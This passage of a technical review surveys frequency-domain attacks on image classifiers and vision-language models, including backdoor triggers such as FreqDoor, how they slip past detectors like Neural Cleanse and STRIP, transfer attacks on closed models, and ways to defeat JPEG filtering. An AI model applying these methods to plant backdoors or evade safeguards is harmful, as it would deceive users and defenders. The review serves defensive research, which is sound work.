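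A defender who has the training set could compare classes instead of single pictures. At 5 per cent poisoning on CIFAR-10, about a third of the pictures in the target class carry the trigger, if the attacker takes them evenly from all classes. If the trigger shifts a coefficient by 5 standard deviations, the class average of that coefficient moves by about 1.7 standard deviations, while chance differences between averages of several thousand pictures are around 0.01. But the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have the training set.

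### Triggers in the low band

FIBA, a 2021 attack developed for medical images, blends the low frequencies of a trigger picture into the target picture. Hammoud and Ghanem compared it with FTrojan on CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the pictures poisoned. FIBA succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time with a clean accuracy of 90.7 per cent, and FTrojan succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time with a clean accuracy of 91.6 per cent. The attacks differed more in how much they changed the pictures. The signal-to-noise ratios imply that FIBA changed pixel values by a typical 27/255, and FTrojan by just over 2/255.

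Low-frequency triggers are, however, more likely to survive if someone filters the picture before it reaches the model. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) overwrites frequencies chosen because they survive common filters. The attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures was 90.6 per cent, compared with 91.1 for a clean model, and the trigger succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. On STL-10, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 74.4 to 72.5 per cent, and the trigger succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time.

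They also varied the frequency on CIFAR-10, adjusting the strength so that each trigger would succeed at least 85 per cent of the time.

| Trigger's frequency (cycles per image) | Typical change per pixel value | Success | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 15.5 | 7/255 | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| About 5 | 16/255 | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| About 3 | 21/255 | 88.2% | 84.7% |

The high-frequency trigger needed the smallest change, but a Gaussian blur removed it. The trigger at about 5 cycles survived the blur but needed more than twice as large a change. The blur was a poor defence in any case, since it reduced clean accuracy to 57 per cent.

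The title calls these triggers invisible, but that is doubtful for the two lower bands. Even their typical change is larger than 14/255, and volunteers had already rated altered pictures poorly when no change exceeded that limit. Yue's group judged visibility by automatic similarity scores, but their trigger scored only about as well as older triggers with visible stripes.

The same attack also works on models that learn without labels. The researchers poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures used to train two general-purpose image encoders, then trained classifiers on top of the encoders for three datasets. The trigger succeeded 91.6 to 99.8 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 points.

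### Missing detail as the trigger

A trigger can remove image content instead of adding it. In *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Liu's group used low-pass filtering as the trigger, and the model learned to give the attacker's label to any image missing its highest frequencies. The filter overwrites those coefficients with c = 0, which is the smallest change possible for a given set of overwritten coefficients.

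With 1 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| CelebA (faces) | 77.9% | 99.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the filter removed all frequencies above 12 cycles per image, which make up more than half of the frequency components but hold little of the image's energy. The model could easily learn the trigger because almost every unaltered photograph has at least some energy in that range.

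Some ordinary pictures, such as small ones that have been enlarged, resemble pictures with the trigger. They might have set off the first version of the backdoor by accident, because it also responded to filters with slightly different cutoff frequencies. Liu and colleagues therefore added training pictures filtered at neighbouring cutoffs, with correct labels. This taught the model to respond to only one cutoff but made the trigger slightly less successful.

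Zeng's detector was trained on added blocks and noise, on the assumption that an attacker adds a pattern. This trigger breaks that assumption because it smooths the image, and smoothing the input again is unlikely to remove it. But the trigger leaves the outer band of the spectrum empty, which is easy to spot by checking for missing energy, so it is hidden mainly from detectors that look for excess energy.

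### What other detectors take for granted

Most of the detectors in these studies don't examine frequencies. They were built for triggers like the white square, and a trigger that covers the whole picture weakens the signs they look for.

| Detector | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small, compact pattern can push every picture to the target label | Missed FTrojan and the triggers of Hammoud and Ghanem and of Yue and colleagues |
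| STRIP | The trigger still works with another picture laid over it | Let through 77% of FTrojan's pictures on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB |
| SentiNet | The trigger occupies one suspicious region | Highlighted the subject itself in the pictures of Yue and colleagues |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned pictures form their own group inside the model | Missed 57% of Yue's poisoned pictures and flagged every clean picture in the target class |

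Wang's group says STRIP failed because laying one picture over another greatly changes the frequencies. Averaging two pictures halves an added trigger and mixes in the second picture's variation at the same frequency. A faint trigger can then become too weak for the model to recognise, whereas a bright white square stays recognisable at half strength. If the trigger instead overwrites a frequency coefficient with a fixed value, averaging changes that value.

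Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when a model's anomaly score exceeds 2. It missed FTrojan, but the backdoored models scored higher than clean ones, at 1.62 versus 1.33 on GTSRB and 1.85 versus 1.25 on CIFAR-10.

### FreqDoor and models that write text

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) applies this kind of trigger to models that generate text about images. When the image contains the trigger, the compromised model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible caption or answer. The user's question contains no trigger.

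FreqDoor moves some of a picture's Fourier amplitudes part of the way towards those of another picture and keeps the original phases. Since the phases determine where the edges lie, the scene stays recognisable. The size of the change at each frequency depends on the two pictures' amplitudes there, so most of the change usually falls in the low frequencies.

The September 2026 preprint covers BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, three families of open models that first appeared in 2023. The attacker changes only the small component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. The table gives success rates.

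| Task | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Captions, COCO | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

The attacker poisoned 40 per cent of the training pictures. This rate would be unrealistic for someone slipping pictures into another developer's data, but here the attacker is a supplier who trains the model and hands it over. The trigger is no more reliable than older ones, since an ordinary patch reached 99.2 per cent on COCO captions with BLIP-2.

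The compromised models answered questions almost equally well with and without the trigger, once the researchers had removed the inserted text. For BLIP-2 on VQAv2, the scores were 0.560 with the trigger and 0.561 without it. The result tables have no row for the original models, so they don't show how much the backdoor reduced ordinary performance.

Prodhan and colleagues also restricted the trigger to one band at a time. The attack succeeded 50 to 56 per cent of the time with only the low band, and never more than 4 per cent of the time with only the middle or high band. FTrojan, by contrast, worked best at middle and high frequencies. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Prodhan's low-band change was much larger (typically 9/255 per pixel value, against less than 1.5/255 for the other bands) and the researchers didn't retrain the models for each band. The test shows which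 part of this trigger the models had learned, and a model trained on a high-frequency trigger might well respond to that instead.

The trigger's success also depended heavily on its strength. With a typical change of about 6/255, it worked 20 to 32 per cent of the time, and at 10/255, 47 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. The claim that the trigger is imperceptible is based on similarity scores, as in most of the earlier studies.

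A trigger carried by low frequencies should survive blurring. With InstructBLIP it mostly did, and the attack still succeeded 76 per cent of the time on Flickr8k. With LLaVA, blurring reduced the success rate from 98 to 9 per cent. LLaVA may have learned to respond to the altered low frequencies only when normal fine detail accompanied them. The low-band test left that detail in place, but blurring removes it.

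The preprint describes FreqDoor as highly resistant to "spectral" detection. This refers to Spectral Signatures, a detector that looks for outliers among the model's internal features and doesn't examine spatial frequency. It performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.58. Beatrix, which checks whether internal features vary together in unusual ways, reached an AUC of 0.99 on BLIP-2 and 0.81 on InstructBLIP, but only 0.58 on LLaVA. STRIP reached 0.87 on BLIP-2 and 0.84 on InstructBLIP, but did worse than chance on LLaVA.

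These detectors date from 2018 to 2023, and none examines a picture's frequencies. FreqDoor keeps the overall shape of a photograph's spectrum, so a detector that looks for excess fine detail would probably miss it. A detector that compares amplitudes across many pictures might catch it, because every triggered picture has moved towards the same source.

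## Do the findings hold for models that read images and text?

In the image encoders that researchers have measured, middle and high frequencies are the easiest to exploit, and fine detail can keep a model from noticing a shape that fills the whole picture. Attacks also mislead many closed commercial models, but the tests don't show which frequencies each model is sensitive to.

### How a picture reaches the language model

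In the usual design, described in *LaCo* (2025), an encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. FreqDoor's attacker retrains this kind of component, the projector.

Software first resizes the picture, and an image encoder then cuts it into square patches. Many open models use an encoder from the CLIP family, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. One common version takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches. It returns one vector for each of the 196 patches, plus a summary vector for the whole picture.

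Shrinking a picture removes its high frequencies. A picture 1,024 pixels wide can hold up to 512 cycles, but one 224 pixels wide can hold only 112. If the software smooths the picture before shrinking it, the finer waves disappear. If it just keeps every fourth pixel, those waves turn into broader ones. For example, a wave with 250 cycles across 1,024 pixels becomes a wave with 6 cycles across 256.

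Cutting the picture into patches preserves all its detail but changes how the model represents the finer parts. A grid 14 patches wide can show at most 7 cycles across the image as differences between patches, so anything finer has to be recorded within each patch's vector. For example, stripes with 56 cycles per image complete four cycles in each patch, so all the patches look alike. The vectors record these stripes only if the encoder learned to keep that kind of detail. Some models also merge or drop patch vectors to save computing time, which can lose more detail.

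### Which frequencies is CLIP sensitive to?

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, measured CLIP's sensitivity to each frequency band by running a gradient-based attack within it and recording how far the encoder's output vector moved. Changes at frequencies from 0 to 30 moved the vector little, while changes at middle and high frequencies moved it a lot. A low-band attack needed a perturbation limit of 16/255 to do the same damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the picture.

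This eightfold penalty is much larger than the 1.6-fold one in Guo and colleagues' white-box attack on an ImageNet classifier. But the two studies measured damage differently, and Nie's low band may have had fewer directions to search than the other bands. In a 224-pixel image, a disc of radius 30 contains about 6 per cent of the waves, and the next ring of the same width contains three times as many.

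Nie's group also removed more and more fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. As they did, CLIP's vectors changed gradually for ordinary pictures but abruptly for attacked ones. So the lower frequencies carry much of what CLIP represents about a picture, even though the encoder is easiest to mislead at higher ones.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how well models detect faint patterns at each frequency. Two InternVL3 models, which answer questions about pictures, did best at middle frequencies and lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed the frequencies they detected best. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring or shrinking test pictures made models rely more on shape and, up to a point, make errors more like people's. The effect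 was especially strong in CLIP-type models with patches of 14 pixels rather than 32, possibly because small patches encourage a model to use fine texture.

### How much do captions change?

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, tested whether small changes in one frequency band alter how a model describes a picture. They added noise to part of the picture's Fourier transform, had the model caption ten altered copies, and kept the copy whose caption differed most from the original. They repeated this for up to five rounds, using only the model's answers.

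They turned each caption into a vector with CLIP and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The search stopped early if the similarity fell below 0.5.

The noise for this task occupied a narrow middle band, from 49 to 51 per cent of the highest frequency. Vice and colleagues wanted changes that people would miss, so they avoided the low band, where changes were visible. The study therefore can't show whether low-frequency noise would have altered the captions more.

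They tested three Qwen models and two BLIP-2 models on ten collections, half of them photographs and half generated pictures. On the main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, average similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 across the collections, so the typical caption remained far from the 0.5 target. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, captions averaging about 35 tokens (words or parts of words) became about 6 tokens shorter. The other four models had average similarities of 0.74 to 0.99.

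Even these modest changes may overstate the effect of the noise. The study does not report how similar two captions of the same unaltered picture are, and its search picked the most unusual of up to 50 captions.

In a second task, the models rated how real pictures looked before and after noise was added to the top 15 per cent of the frequency range. The results varied widely. Qwen2-VL-7B classed 91.6 per cent of COCO photographs as real before and 91.0 per cent after. For the larger BLIP-2 model on photographs from Flickr, the share fell from 78 to 23 per cent.

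The high-frequency noise also changed captions less than the middle-band noise. On photographs, average similarity was 0.87 with the high band and 0.83 with the middle band. But the researchers had chosen the high-frequency noise for its effect on the realism ratings, so the comparison favours the middle band.

The "middle" band also depends on the size of the picture. At 1,024 pixels, it lies between 250 and 370 cycles per image, depending on how one defines the highest frequency. In a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, it lies between about 8 and 12. A model that shrinks large pictures to 224 pixels can't receive waves of 250 cycles in their original form.

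### FRA-Attack and closed models

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) present FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The attack aims to make a model describe one picture as if it were another, which is harder than changing a caption. It alters the first picture until three CLIP encoders give it vectors similar to those of the second. It then relies on the change also working on other models, as transfer attacks between classifiers do.

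The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures with a budget of 16/255. Each target model described the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares FRA-Attack with M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack they tested.

| Closed model | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
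|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 67.4% |

FRA-Attack's success changed by less than 3 points when three of these models reasoned before answering. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the models' perception of the image before reasoning starts.

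On six open models, success rates ranged from 28.0 per cent for Gemma 3 to 87.1 per cent for GLM-4.6V. The figure for Gemma may be too high. Four older attacks that almost never worked on the other models scored 9 to 16 per cent on Gemma, so GPT-4o may have rated some of its descriptions as similar by chance.

The success rates also depend on how similar the descriptions have to be. Success fell to 26.8 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 58.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and to 3.8 and 12.1 per cent with a threshold of 0.9. The attack often changes the main subject that a model reports, but the new description seldom matches the target's closely.

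### What the two frequency steps contribute

FRA-Attack uses frequency in two steps. It compares the encoders' patch vectors after a DCT, and it smooths the pixel gradient before each update. The smoothing keeps about 87 per cent of a wave with 14 cycles per image, 52 per cent of one with 56 cycles, and 16 per cent of the finest wave along one axis.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
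|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without gradient smoothing | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without the patch DCT | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

The results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so several of these differences are close to noise. The number of encoders mattered much more. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, the success rate was only 6, 23 and 14 per cent on the same three models.

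The researchers also varied the strength of the smoothing on 100 pairs and six models. Average success was 62.8 per cent without smoothing, 69.0 per cent at the chosen strength and 53.5 per cent at the strongest setting. Very light smoothing gave 60.5 per cent, lower than no smoothing, which suggests that noise accounts for a few points of these differences. The evidence favours moderate smoothing, but not an attack confined to low frequencies.

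The filtering tests support this reading. They used 100 pairs, apparently the same ones as the unfiltered results below.

| Treatment of the altered picture | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

The blur was mild. With the stated settings, it leaves 98 per cent of a wave with 14 cycles per image, 79 per cent at 56 cycles and 57 per cent of the finest wave along one axis. Yet the attack's average success rate fell from 60 to 18 per cent. Halving the whole budget left it at 28 per cent, although the researchers recomputed the attack for the smaller budget.

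FRA-Attack therefore depends heavily on fine pixel detail, even though it smooths the gradient. This is probably partly because each update keeps only the sign of each value, which restores some of the fine detail. JPEG compression had little effect, presumably because a perturbation this large survives much of the rounding.

### Frequency across pixels and across patches

The other step in FRA-Attack uses "frequency" in a different sense. It takes the vectors e₀ to e₁₉₅ of the 196 patches and applies the DCT along that list:

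F(k) = Σₙ eₙ cos(π(n + ½)k / 196)

When k is 0, every cosine equals 1, so F(0) is the sum of all the vectors and reflects what the patches have in common. For any other k, the cosines add up to zero. Anything that all patches share cancels out, and only the differences between them remain. **"Low frequency" here means roughly what the patches share, and "high frequency" means what differs between them.**

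A picture of four patches shows that the high-frequency components don't necessarily capture textures and edges, although Yuan and colleagues say they do. Encoders usually list patches row by row, so the order is top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The examples reduce each patch's vector to a single number, which measures stripe strength in the first picture below and brightness in the other two.

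| Picture | Frequency in pixels | Patch values | Patch-sequence frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes everywhere | High | 2, 2, 2, 2 | All energy at k = 0 |
| Light top, dark bottom | Low | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 85% at k = 1 |
| Light left, dark right | Low | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 85% at k = 3, the highest |

The fine stripes have the lowest possible patch frequency because every patch contains the same stripes. The other two pictures differ only by a quarter turn, yet one has most of its energy at the low end of the patch spectrum and the other at the high end. Real encoders also mix in each patch's position and surroundings, so identical patches don't get exactly the same vector, but the two kinds of frequency are still different.

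In the full grid, a left-right difference repeats every 14 places along the list. That makes 14 cycles over the 196 patches, or k = 28. FRA-Attack treats everything from k = 10 upwards as high frequency, so even the broadest left-right difference counts as high frequency.

This may also explain why the exact cutoff hardly mattered. Average success stayed between 60.0 and 60.7 per cent for cutoffs from 5 to 20, and in an encoder with 196 patches the component at k = 28 is above all of those cutoffs. The researchers' maps of high-frequency energy highlight main subjects such as a clock tower or a fire hydrant, which stand out because their patches differ from the background, whether or not they contain more fine detail.

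FRA-Attack's preference for high-frequency patch features is compatible with the finding that smooth perturbations often transfer well, because a smooth change in pixels can alter one side of a picture more than the other and so change the "high-frequency" part of the patch list. The attack favours lower frequencies in the pixel gradient and higher ones in the patch vectors.

### Other uses of frequency inside these models

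Methods that shorten the list of patch vectors also work with the frequencies of features, not pixels. *Fourier Compressor* (2025) applies a DCT to the encoder's output and relies on the DCT's tendency to pack most of a signal into the low frequencies. *Spectral Evolution-Guided Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead suppresses low frequencies and keeps the patches whose remaining spectrum changes most from one layer to the next. *Frequency-Modulated Visual Restoration for Matryoshka Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adjusts the low- and high-frequency parts of compressed features to recover lost content. None of these designs by itself shows which pixel frequencies a model needs.

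*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) instead measures how coarse or fine a model's attention pattern is across the patch grid. Asking whether there is a cat in the picture calls for coarse layout, while asking the colour of a cup to the left of a chair calls for local detail. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) feeds low, middle and high frequencies from the picture itself into a CLIP-based model, so its bands can be compared more directly with those in the studies of classifiers.

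### Large shapes that models miss

Sensitivity to fine detail can also make a model miss information that is plainly present in the low frequencies. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, generated 112 pictures that each hide a large word or object in an ordinary scene. For example, the light and dark areas of a street scene might spell out "New York". People can find the hidden content by looking from farther away.

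Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the hidden content in at most 5.36 per cent of the pictures when asked directly. Naming the correct answer in the question raised the highest score only to 10.71 per cent. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored 91 to 100 per cent.

A picture of that size can hold at most 16 to 64 cycles, so the models could recognise the shape from fairly low frequencies. At full size, however, the scene built from finer detail dominated their answers. This resembles the hybrid images used to test people.

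Shrinking a picture can also help by making the shape cover fewer patches. LLaVA-1.5 provides a partial check because it resizes every picture to the same size before encoding it, so shrinking mainly blurs the picture for this model. It improved from 0 to 91 per cent on hidden words and 98 per cent on hidden objects, which suggests that removing fine detail was enough. Testing blurred pictures at full size would show whether this also holds for models that accept different sizes.

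The weakness persisted into early 2026. *SMSP* (2026) found that accuracy fell by more than 65 per cent on pictures with hidden characters, compared with clean pictures of the same characters, even for the most advanced models it tested. It attributes the drop to strong high-frequency backgrounds that draw the models' attention away from the hidden content.

### Gaps in the evidence on the newest models

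None of these studies measures how sensitive a closed model is to each frequency band. FRA-Attack's success on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a perturbation containing many frequencies can transfer, but not which of those frequencies made the attack work. Developers have released newer models since those tests.

A Fourier heat map could help because it requires only a model's answers. Researchers could add waves of different frequencies to the pictures and count how many descriptions change at each frequency, compared with repeated descriptions of the unaltered pictures. They would also have to vary the size of the pictures, since a provider's resizing can remove a wave before the encoder receives it.

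Yuan and colleagues also tested only descriptions of pictures, and they warn that their method was not designed for screenshots full of text or for line drawings. Reading a small label or choosing a button on a screen could depend on quite different frequencies than naming the subject of a photograph does.

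## Can a defender filter or train the weakness away?

Filtering works well against attackers who don't expect it, but much less well against those who do. Training can protect a model against attacks on a chosen part of the spectrum, but it often makes the model more vulnerable in another part or less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### What JPEG rounds away

JPEG compression is an easy filter to put in front of a model because nearly all image software includes it. It divides each of the 64 DCT coefficients in a block by its own fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. Opening the picture multiplies that number by the same step. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 11 for the wave with half a cycle across the block and 99 for the finest pattern.

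Suppose both coefficients are zero in the original picture and an attacker adds 10 to each.

| | Half a cycle across | Finest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel (grey levels) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Step | 11 | 99 |
| 10 divided by the step | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| After rounding | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient in the opened picture | 11 | 0 |

Neither the fine change nor the broad one alters any pixel by as much as three grey levels. JPEG compression erases the fine change but keeps the broad one and slightly enlarges it.

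JPEG removes a change to a zero coefficient if the change is smaller than half the quantization step. If a perturbation moves every pixel by 8/255 and spreads its energy evenly over the 64 patterns, a typical coefficient changes by 8. Half the step is below 8 for only 8 of the 64 patterns, all with at most 1.5 cycles per block in either direction. JPEG therefore removes most of this noise in smooth parts of a picture, where most coefficients are near zero.

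Rounding can also help an attacker who knows the quantization table. With a step of 11, JPEG rounds a coefficient of 5 to 0 and a coefficient of 6 to 11, so an attacker can raise a 5 to 6 and JPEG will turn that change of 1 into a change of 11.

A defender can compress more strongly. At quality 10, the usual software raises the smaller step to 55. This erases a change of 10 there too, but it also erases much of the picture's own content.

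### An attacker who expects JPEG

The simplest way past the filter is to stay in the low band, as Guo and colleagues' black-box attack did. An attacker who has the model's gradients can instead include the filter in the gradient calculation. Rounding makes this harder, because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Attackers commonly get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real filter to see how the model responds, but compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the filter.

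*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites PRAC, an earlier attack on Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success from 93.3 to 21.6 per cent. Optimising the attack through JPEG compression raised its success to 53.3 per cent, recovering a little under half of the loss.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG quality setting either. Lin's team altered photographs containing text, within a budget of 8/255, to make the model misread them. The images then passed through a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 20. The model answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly when the attacker had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5 per cent.

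Yin and colleagues explained in 2019 that such filters should fail because an ordinary model is fragile at nearly every frequency, so removing the high ones leaves an attacker many others to use. Maiya and colleagues think the filters gained their reputation from a faulty inference. Blurring and JPEG compression stopped some early attacks, mostly on CIFAR-10, and researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency. Similarly, detectors that looked for excess fine detail missed smooth backdoor triggers.

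### Why the low band has to stay

A defender can't filter out the low frequencies as well, because that would remove content the model needs. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to their middle or high frequencies, then tested them on whole pictures. The networks trained on middle frequencies labelled about 33 per cent correctly, and those trained on high frequencies about 15 per cent. Some of these errors arose because the training pictures were filtered and the test pictures weren't, but a defender who filters only the incoming pictures also creates a mismatch.

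This also makes it hard to use filtering to test where in the spectrum an attack lies. If a model fails on an attacked picture after someone removes the low frequencies, the failure is weak evidence about the attack, since the model would also have failed on the clean picture filtered the same way.

The lowest-frequency waves are an exception. Yin and colleagues also tested two of their filtered ImageNet networks on damaged pictures. One was limited to waves up to 22 cycles, and the other was trained without the average brightness and the waves that run purely across or down the picture.

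| Test pictures | No filter | Low-pass | Lowest waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Seen through frosted glass | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Fog brightens the whole picture, so it makes sense that ignoring the average brightness helps. But the same filter made the network worse on noise and blur, and on CIFAR-10 a similar filter didn't help even with fog. These tests used accidental damage, not attacks. An attacker who knew about the second filter could avoid it without losing anything, because it lets nearly all of the low band through.

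### Training on noisy or attacked pictures

Training has a similar trade-off. Yin and colleagues compared four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network: ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise added to the images, adversarial training, and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of image transformations. They tested each network on 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths.

| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
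|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average over all damage | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, relative to the image's strength at those frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it first obscures a photograph's high frequencies, which are faint. A network trained on images with this noise learns to rely on low frequencies, which fog changes.

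The last row divides a network's error rate on each kind of damage by the ordinary network's error rate and averages the ratios, so lower is better. Adversarial training raised average accuracy but scored worse than ordinary training on this measure, because a small loss on an easy test can outweigh a larger gain on a hard one. On brightened pictures, the error rate rises from 5 per cent with ordinary training to 13 per cent with adversarial training, a ratio of 2.6. On shot noise, it falls from 32 to 17 per cent, a ratio of 0.5.

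AutoAugment did best even though its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean pictures. Yin's team removed its brightness and contrast changes because they were too similar to the test. AutoAugment's variety probably helps because it keeps any single frequency band from becoming useless during training. On pixelated pictures, though, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and its heat map showed that it was more fragile at some frequencies. None of the scores in the table measures accuracy under attack.

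### Fog-like noise and low-frequency attacks

Even if training on Gaussian noise protects the high frequencies, training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily protect against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", a random sum of waves with the same typical strength at each frequency as the fog in their test. Its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent in the lightest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent in the heaviest.

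Their explanation is that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is there.

Maiya and colleagues thought their results contradicted this. They trained networks against perturbations confined to one of four bands, or to one of the 64 block patterns, and then attacked each network across the spectrum. On all three datasets, a network trained against low-frequency perturbations resisted low-frequency attacks well.

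Both findings can be true. Yin's network also became more robust to individual low-frequency waves after training on fog noise; it failed only on fog. Fog noise matches fog's energy at each frequency but not its phases. Fog also lowers the contrast of whatever lies behind it, which independent noise doesn't do. Training seems to protect a network against the kind of change in its training images, and two changes with the same spectrum can still be different kinds.

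In Maiya's tests, the attacker knew the model and used its gradients, but had to keep each attack within an assigned frequency band. A real attacker would choose the least protected band. Training on middle- or high-frequency patterns protected a fairly wide range of frequencies, while training on low-frequency patterns protected a narrower range.

The researchers therefore also trained against both halves of the spectrum at once, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each training step goes to the lower half:

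δ = λ · α sign(G_low) + (1 − λ) · α sign(G_high)

Here α is the step size, and G_low and G_high are the parts of the loss gradient in patterns 0 to 31 and 32 to 63. On ImageNet, a larger λ made the network more robust but less accurate on clean pictures, because it learned to rely less on frequencies that carry useful information. At λ = 0.9 robustness dropped steeply, because the training then barely covered patterns 32 to 48, which the network still used. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed as λ increased, because high frequencies matter more there.

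For ImageNet, this directly addresses Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency perturbations got through older defences. But the defender has to know which bands the model uses and cover all of them.

### A penalty on sensitivity

The training penalty of Krishnamachari and colleagues moves a network's sensitive band without any attacks during training. It turns the loss L into:

L + λ · Σ Pₖ, summed over the frequencies k that the network should ignore

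Pₖ is the share of the gradient's energy at frequency k, and training pushes that energy into the bands outside the sum. To favour low frequencies in an image N pixels wide, the sum covers every k above N/6, or about 37 cycles in a 224-pixel image.

The penalty made CIFAR-10 networks far less dependent on fine detail. When everything above 5 cycles was removed from the pictures, the penalised network labelled 78.3 per cent correctly, compared with 18.6 per cent for an ordinary network. Another version rewards the network for spreading its sensitivity over all frequency bands. On 25 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 84.6 to 88.5 per cent on clean pictures and from 44.6 to 59.7 per cent in fog. Accuracy in fog was only 13.7 per cent with adversarial training.

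The main experiments cover filtered and damaged pictures and include no figures for accuracy under attack. They do include the spectra of attacks, which moved to whichever band the penalty had left sensitive. This is a poor sign for the penalty as a defence. Its formula depends only on the share of the gradient in each band, so the gradient can stay as large as before, and an attacker who follows it can do just as much damage in another band.

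A penalty that favours low frequencies could even help an attacker who queries the model, because random low-frequency steps work better when more of the gradient is at low frequencies.

### Wavelets inside the network

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, combine adversarial training with a wavelet layer near the end of the network. The layer applies a Haar transform to the network's internal features instead of the pixels, so each square of four values a, b, c and d becomes:

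(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a − b − c + d)/2

It then averages these four numbers. In the sum, b, c and d cancel, leaving 2a, so the average is a/2. The layer therefore keeps one value in four at half strength and discards the other three. The researchers intend the average as a compromise between low and high frequencies that discards neither, but any effect it has on robustness doesn't come from balancing them.

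The layer's benefit was small. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 54.8 per cent with the layer and 54.5 per cent for the closest adversarially trained network without it. That 0.3-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs of the network without the layer, which was about 0.7 points. A version that kept only the Haar average scored 54.9 per cent. When Yan's team added the layer to a narrower network, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.8 points.

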